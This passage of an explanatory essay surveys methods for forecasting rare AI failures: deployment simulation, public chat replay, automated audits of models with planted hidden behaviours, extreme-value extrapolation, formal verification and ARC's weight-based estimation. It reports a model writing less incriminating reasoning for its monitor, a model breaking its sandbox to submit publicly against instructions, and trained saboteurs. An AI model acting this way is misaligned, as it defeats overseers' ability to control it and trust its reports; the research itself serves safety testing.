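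OpenAI discounts the last of these figures because a mix of models had done the original work. It gives more weight to the finding that a judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. It also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in the simulation and in real use. When the company excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness of an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring if models that suspect a test usually say so in their reasoning. The most direct check would be to compare these rates with how often Astra voices such awareness in its own real work.

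The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning to recognise misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Part of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, rather than a real decrease. Transformer, a news outlet, reported that Tomek Korbak, who helped to develop deployment simulation, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend towards less readable reasoning.

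### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Outsiders can't repeat the main study, because only OpenAI has its users' private conversations. The researchers therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to roughly estimate which faults are common, but not to tell which of two similar models is better.

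Replaying old conversations can still reveal new faults. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in replayed WildChat conversations as in real use. Users had written those WildChat messages more than a year before the model existed. Some faults apparently depend little on the details of the conversation, so an outdated sample may be good enough to forecast them.

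The forecasts were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks, with an average error about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses must account for much of that average, since 95% of all the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat contains few contexts involving tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

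Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults too. The agreement could also mean that a model's conduct in everyday chats indicates how it would act when the stakes are high. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking.

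### What old conversations leave out

Replayed conversations sample past contexts, but releasing a new model can change the mix of contexts in which it is used, because people ask more of a more capable model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use by its staff, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and made the public submission. According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up.

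OpenAI doesn't say whether deployment simulation was among the tests that missed these failures, so the failures don't count directly against the method. But the tasks people give a model that soon gives up are a poor sample of those they will give one that can work for days. After improving its safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but the model didn't always attempt the same thing again, partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a fix works.

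The simulation also covers only one reply, and the conversation before it took place with the older model. If a new model flatters someone a little in every message, a replay will show the first flattering reply but not how the conversation would go after ten of them. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. Even so, the simulation missed a large rise in encouraging emotional reliance, which one would expect to build up over time. The study doesn't establish whether it missed the rise because it simulated only one reply.

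The sample for the chat forecasts misses some contexts entirely, because Williams and colleagues left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. A company that builds control systems would probably use a business account or a coding tool, so the programmer in Tibet could be missing after all.

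A forecast can also look more accurate than it is because the same grading model measured both the predicted and the real rates. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low. The comparison after release therefore tests whether behaviour in the simulation carries over to real use, but not whether the grader detects misbehaviour.

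No outside team appears to have published a replication, and other developers don't seem to have published comparable forecasts alongside the rates they later observed. In the closest parallel, the UK AI Security Institute used tasks based on its own staff's work with Claude, but it didn't forecast rates among the public. OpenAI has continued the practice, and estimated rates of forbidden content from representative user conversations before it released GPT-5.5.

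The difficulty of detecting rare faults is the hardest limitation to remove. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

An overall rate also hides the risk in a rare context, as it did for the road worker behind the traffic cones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular combination of illness and medicine, and the model gives dangerous advice in 10% of those. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about two failures, or one in 100,000. Patients with that combination would face a risk of one in ten.

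## Searching for failures and calculating their probability

Random samples usually miss very rare failures, even if they come from real conversations. Testers can instead search for contexts that cause failures, extrapolate from the most failure-prone inputs in a small sample, or work out a network's behaviour from its weights.

### Searching for bad contexts

An automated search tries a context, scores how close the model came to misbehaving, and uses the score to choose the next context. If the scores are a useful guide, the search may need only a few hundred tries to find a failure that random sampling would find once in a billion tries. But finding a failure doesn't show how often it will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter, and can miss common behaviour by varying the wrong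 part of the input.

*Eliciting bad contexts* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the general problem. A model behaves well in context A but would misbehave in a related context B, for example by inserting a security hole into code. The task is to find B, given A and the model. B is a string of text, and anyone can check a candidate by running the model, but there are too many candidates to check them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible prompts of 50 words.

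The post assumes that the model in some sense "knows" about B and could describe it if it were honest. That might be true of a model that is planning to misbehave, although one commenter doubts that even such a model keeps a list of the situations in which it would misbehave. The assumption is less plausible for an ordinary fault. For example, nothing suggests that DeepSeek-R1 could have told its testers that mentioning Tibet would make its code worse.

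The researchers expect a reliable solution to require access to the network's internals. They suggest finding a pattern of activity that accompanies the bad behaviour and then searching for natural inputs that produce the pattern. They write that none of these approaches work yet.

Jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, complicate the goal of the search. With enough effort, an attacker may be able to make almost any language model produce almost any output, so a search over all strings will nearly always find a failure but reveal little about ordinary use. A commenter suggests restricting the search to plausible text. The researchers believe "bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks" is a sensible idea but admit it is hard to define.

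### How good are the searchers?

Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by planting faults and counting how many it finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into a language model in four ways, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An auditing agent, itself a language model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right.

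With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where nine of the 12 additional tools made the agent do worse than chat alone.

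One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, while behaving normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Having a model write the user's messages can therefore sometimes reveal the context in which it misbehaves, at least when its training data were full of that context.

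Anthropic has tested its own audits in a similar way. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five correctly.

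The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging the results over thousands of transcripts obscured them. The researcher found those two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. None of the three tried to hide, so the result is reassuring about open sabotage but doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that recognises tests.

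These success rates help testers judge how much a search that finds nothing should lower their estimate of the chance of a fault. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a search that detects such a fault 35.5% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 6.7%. It would be 4.5% if the search had a 58% detection rate, and 8.0% if the rate were 22.2%.

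Repeated searches aren't independent, because the same searcher tends to miss the same faults. If they were, 16 failures at the 35.5% success rate would lower the chance of a fault to about one in 10,000. Using chat alone, the *AuditBench* agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16.

The *AuditBench* figures may also be too favourable. Its agent was told that every model had something wrong with it, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Souly and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four leading models, which lowers the probability of sabotage by an unknown amount. To support a claim about all contexts, a search would need a known, very high success rate at finding the kinds of fault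 that real models have.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A test usually records only whether an answer was acceptable. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so an input that produced a safe answer may have had a one-in-100 chance of producing a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the input's elicitation probability. It distinguishes near misses from inputs that were never likely to cause a failure.

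Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 inputs. One input in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, for inputs that are ten times as rare. If the pattern continues, one input in 10,000 will have a probability above 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will have one above 10⁻¹. All 1,000 inputs would probably have passed an ordinary test, yet the worst of 100,000 would produce a dangerous answer about one time in ten.

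In general, let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one input in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*β*),

where *C* and *β* are constants. In the example, *β* is about 0.30, because 10^0.30 is about 2. Taking logarithms again turns the curve into a straight line, with −ln(−ln *Q*) rising in proportion to ln *n*. Jones's team fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extend it.

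The justification comes from extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three kinds of distribution, however the ordinary values are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives the straight line.

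The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁸ by repeated sampling would take hundreds of millions of answers, so the researchers chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated its probability by multiplying the probabilities the tested model gave to each successive word.

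The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and the extreme-value method to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten (a factor of about 250). It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

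A fixed sentence is only a stand-in for all the harmful answers a model might give. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled complete answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The total risk across many inputs matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 inputs each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. The team's method can forecast this total risk too, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten from samples of 1,000.

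All these forecasts depend on the tail keeping its shape beyond the sample. Suppose one input in 50,000 combines a particular illness with a particular medicine, and the model gives dangerous advice in half of those cases. A sample of 1,000 inputs has only a 2% chance of including that combination. If the sample misses it, the ten highest scores all come from other kinds of question, and a line through them carries no information about the combination. About two in 100,000 real questions would include the combination, and these could be much more dangerous than the line predicts.

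A tester can check the line by forecasting from 1,000 inputs and then measuring 100,000, but this only shows whether the line holds up to 100,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 in their experiments, while popular chatbots receive billions of messages. The method also depends on the sample having the same mix of inputs as actual use. The sample therefore can't support a claim about all contexts, because it can't rule out a separate group of rarer failures.

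### Proving a property for a region of inputs

Formal verification proves that a network has some property for every input in a precisely defined region, so it gives certainty instead of an estimate. The small network that classified "sick" as a complaint in hotel reviews and as praise in skateboarding reviews shows how this works. Its output was max(0, *s* − *k*) − max(0, *s* + *k* − 1), where *s* stood for the word and *k* for the topic. Suppose both inputs can now take values between 0 and 1, and a tester wants to prove that the output is positive whenever *s* is at least 0.9 and *k* is at most 0.1.

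The first hidden unit's value is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The second's is at most 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.1. The output is therefore at least 0.7 everywhere in the region. This bound covers infinitely many inputs, and the tester calculated it without running the network on any of them.

The bound is less useful for a larger region. If *s* can be as low as 0.65 and *k* as high as 0.35, the same steps give a lower bound of −0.05, although the output never falls below 0.3. This happens because the method combines the worst value of each unit, even though no single input produces both. Splitting the range of *s* in half and treating each half separately raises the bound to 0.125, which completes the proof. In a network with many units, these errors build up from layer to layer, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

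Researchers have compared their verification programs at a yearly competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One long-standing benchmark is a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. With so few inputs, a region can cover a meaningful range of situations, such as every approach from a certain distance and direction. The competition has also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but there the properties concern small pixel changes to particular pictures.

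Memory is one limit on the size of network these methods can handle. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), standard methods must keep all the weights and the data for the bounds on a single graphics processor. Dividing the work between two processors roughly halved the peak memory each one needed but loosened the bounds. Their test used small networks that read handwritten digits, whereas leading language models have many billions of weights.

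Even with unlimited memory, a tester who wanted to verify a chatbot in all contexts would have to define both the inputs and the acceptable answers mathematically. "No pixel changes by more than 1%" defines a set of images exactly, but nobody has a formula for "every message from a worried parent" or for "dangerous medical advice".

### Calculating a failure rate from the weights

If a network sometimes fails, no one can prove that it never does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate how often a network fails, including failures too rare to appear in any sample. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network has established that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.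 Observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

Three million is a rough figure, since a one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million samples. Estimating each condition's probability to within about 10% would take about 100 million samples per condition, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

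Multiplying the three rates can replace direct testing only if the conditions are independent. If one context in a billion makes all three conditions true together, the real probability is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, yet the three separate rates hardly change. Butler and Finelli's example of three separately written programs had the same weakness. In ARC's approach, independence has to follow from how the network works, and a tester can't assume it just because the samples showed no connection.

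ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" method, but uses the term for methods that never assume unseen inputs behave like the ones already checked. Suppose a network takes *n* binary digits, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the inputs that haven't been checked. That estimate would change only if the method found a structural reason for the outputs of 1. Worden recommends the same caution for a lookup table of unknown origin.

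ARC conjectures that such a cautious method can do as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. If the outputs have variance *V*, the average of *N* random samples has an expected squared error of *V*/*N*. Under the principle, for any type of network, some mechanistic method would do at least as well with about the same amount of computation, on average over a range of questions about the network. The method is also given an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights. An algorithm must be able to use this explanation, but people don't have to understand it. Research on features inside networks, by contrast, mostly aims at explanations that people can read.

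ARC hopes that a method at least as good as sampling in every case will greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. The method is useful only if someone can also find the explanation it relies on. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build this explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

### What ARC has shown so far

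The simplest case is a single hidden unit that adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the total has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A standard formula gives the unit's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running the network. In later layers, the units depend on shared inputs, so the calculation also has to track how the units vary together.

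*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks with random weights. It proved that for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, its method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units per layer. The proof covers a restricted class of hidden units, but experiments with ordinary ones gave similar results. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

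The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many random runs would have a 99% chance of never producing the event.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar results for several mathematical problems with random components, and partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights is trained.

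This work doesn't yet apply to the networks people use, because it covers networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method keeps only the simplest relationships between units, while training can make particular complicated ones important. An explanation of a trained network would have to identify those. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the center concedes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

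In the worst case, studying only the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to study how structure forms during training.

In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The director thinks that good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them probably isn't practical. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, describes one step in finding explanations as crucial and extremely hard. A later reply says that ARC's current plan probably doesn't need that step. Both the director's estimate and the reply are judgements about research that ARC hasn't done yet.

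### What replaces a representative test

Even a complete explanation of a chatbot's weights wouldn't reveal what people will ask it. ARC acknowledges in its overview that nobody can deduce how often users want help with homework rather than relationships, so someone has to measure it. ARC accepts sampling for this purpose because users' questions haven't been shaped to look good to testers, whereas training may have shaped a model's behaviour that way. A calculation from the weights would therefore still need a representative sample of inputs, but it wouldn't have to assume that the model's behaviour on those inputs is representative.

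| Method | What it assumes about untested contexts | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The searcher would have found any bad context that matters | A trigger of a kind that the searcher doesn't try |
| Extreme-value forecast | The mix of inputs stays the same and the tail keeps its shape | A separate group of rare failures |
| Formal verification | Inputs stay inside the region, and the property captures what matters | An input outside the region, or harm that the property omits |
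| Calculation from the weights | The explanation includes all the important structure, and the mix of inputs is known | A shared cause missing from the explanation |

Because these assumptions differ, testers can use one method to check another. Suppose an extreme-value forecast predicts that the worst of 100,000 inputs has a 10% chance of causing a failure, and a search then finds an ordinary-looking question that causes one 90% of the time. If testers find in usage records that people ask that kind of question more than once in 100,000 messages, the tail doesn't have the shape the forecast assumed. If nobody has ever asked it, the forecast may still be right for present use, but it can't be relied on if people start asking it.
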